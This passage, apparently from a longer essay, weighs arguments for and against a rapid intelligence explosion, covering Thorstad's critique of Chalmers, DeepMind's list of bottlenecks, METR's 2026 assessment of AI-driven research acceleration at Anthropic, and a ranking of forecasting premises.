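- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, keeping up the steady doubling of transistors on a chip came to require 18 times as much research effort.
- One bottleneck is enough to slow everything. If nine tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster.
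- Growth meets physical limits, such as the heat a circuit can stand and the size of atoms.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

Thorstad also attacks Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a fairly small advantage in ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. In a 2022 working paper with the same title, Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It is also unclear whether Turing's advantage as a designer was small, or whether it came from general intelligence.

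Genewein and colleagues answer the second reason. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many artificial ones within hours by moving computing from other work. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the company could run them permanently after little more than a year. Thorstad replies that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who works on it. Both can be right for a while, since a sudden increase in researchers can outpace the growing difficulty until the number of researchers stops rising so fast, though experiments would still take time and computing.

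The argument from chess ratings is weaker than it looks, because the scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Thorstad asked his opponents to name a plausible measure that does rise exponentially. METR's later work on time horizons offers a candidate, since on the recent trend they grow about tenfold a year, roughly as fast as effective compute. But whether doubling the length of a task doubles intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined, and Chalmers concedes that his argument works only on some scales.

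Thorstad's arguments are strongest against an intelligence explosion within months, which superintelligence does not require. He notes that intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. Most people who expect superintelligence would still count a thousandfold increase by the 2040s as superintelligence.

### DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

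Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They list seven things that could slow or stop progress from AGI to superintelligence.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new training data | Simulations, practice and data that AI produces |
| Money and resources | Chips, energy and investment cannot keep growing | Revenue from AI and more efficient systems |
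| Neural networks | The current approach cannot reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Many artificial researchers who choose better experiments |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning from the world, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody can judge general work above the human level | AI that helps people to create and mark tests |
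| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or companies limit AI | Competition between companies and countries |

Most of these problems concern whether superhuman AI can be built. The abstraction and evaluation problems also affect how far past human level engineers could take it. To illustrate the abstraction problem, Genewein and colleagues imagine a current model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. If they are right, a single system might level off near human level while groups of such systems continued to improve. The evaluation problem is smallest in mathematics, where a program can check a proof nobody understands, and largest for advice whose results take years to appear.

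Deliberate slowdown is the only item that depends mainly on what people want. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Chalmers counts active prevention as a defeater, so a slowdown could make every forecast date wrong without refuting any premise.

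### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

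METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain. Sudden jumps can also have other causes. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that the advances behind an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, came without significant help from AI.

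Individual speed-ups were larger than the company's. Staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had estimated in July that an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, one standard economic model gives

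8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The assumptions came from one METR staff member, Thomas Kwa, and others at METR disagreed with them. The calculation still shows why a large gain in one part of a job can produce a much smaller gain overall, as Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks predicts.

The assessment counts against the idea that research is already getting harder faster than AI can help. METR also saw no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in its conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check that evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that publishing the details might help others go faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development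 Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

A doubling of speed does not establish the proportionality thesis. Like the comparison with Turing, it is an observation from one period, and it is compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself. In the simplest form of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop of strength 0.59 eventually multiplies the progress due to outside inputs by

1 / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4.

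Progress would then be more than twice as fast as without the loop, but it would stop accelerating. With a loop above 1, progress could also double in speed before becoming much faster still. Measurements over several more generations would help distinguish the two cases, especially if staff numbers and computing grew steadily in the meantime.

### The record on dates

Chalmers lists four predictions. Good's for 2000 and Yudkowsky's for 2021 have failed. The writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, so both predictions are still open.

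Yudkowsky's forecast shows how a predicted date can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years, and that once machines did the research, their own speed would shorten the interval to one year, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to no more than four years, however many doublings there are. But he extrapolated from hardware, and Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software.

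Forecasters have also underestimated progress. Cotra moved her date about ten years earlier after two years. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. Both forecasters could correct these mistakes about rates of progress without changing their views about minds.

### Ranking the premises

The table ranks the premises, and the numbers that stand in for them, by how much they move a forecast.

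| | Premise or number | Range that people defend | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns to research | A loop of strength 0.5 to 1.2 | Superintelligence could follow AGI within a few years, or only after decades |
| 2 | Computing needed (buildability) | 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP | 17 years at current growth, 43 at the growth Cotra expected |
| 3 | Growth of effective compute (buildability) | 4.5 to 37.5 times a year | About five years for a millionfold increase |
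| 4 | Room above human level (non-optimality) | Almost none to about 20 orders of magnitude | None on AGI, but could rule out superintelligence |
| 5 | Computability (part of reproducibility) | True or false | Small for work that computers already do, otherwise a delay of unknown length |
| 6 | Materialism | True or false | Almost none unless something non-physical limits performance |

The order of the first three depends on what is being forecast. Returns to research matter most for the time between AGI and superintelligence, while the amount of computing needed matters more for the date of AGI.

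The room for improvement above human level matters to forecasts mainly if it is small. Effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year, so whether physics leaves room for 10 or 20 orders of magnitude makes no difference for about the next ten years. But a limit only slightly above human ability, which Chollet thinks likely, would rule out a superintelligence that depended on better thinking, rather than just delay it. Machines could then surpass people only through speed, memory and numbers.

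Doubts about materialism or computability lower every probability in a forecast of superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that neither a soul nor non-computable physics stands in the way. The date by which they think superintelligence is 50% likely is then the date they would give for 53% if they had no such doubts, since 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. This usually delays the 50% date only slightly. If they are 80% sure, the 53% becomes 62.5%, and the delay could be many years if the forecast is spread over a century. If they are less than 50% sure, there is no date by which they think superintelligence is 50% likely.

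Few people who publish forecasts have doubts that large, so these premises explain little of the disagreement among forecasters. They explain more of the disagreement between forecasters and people who think superintelligence will never come. The attention premises receive does not always match how much they affect forecasts. Twenty-seven authors commented on Chalmers's paper in the symposium. Several discussed whether a machine could have a mind, but Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.
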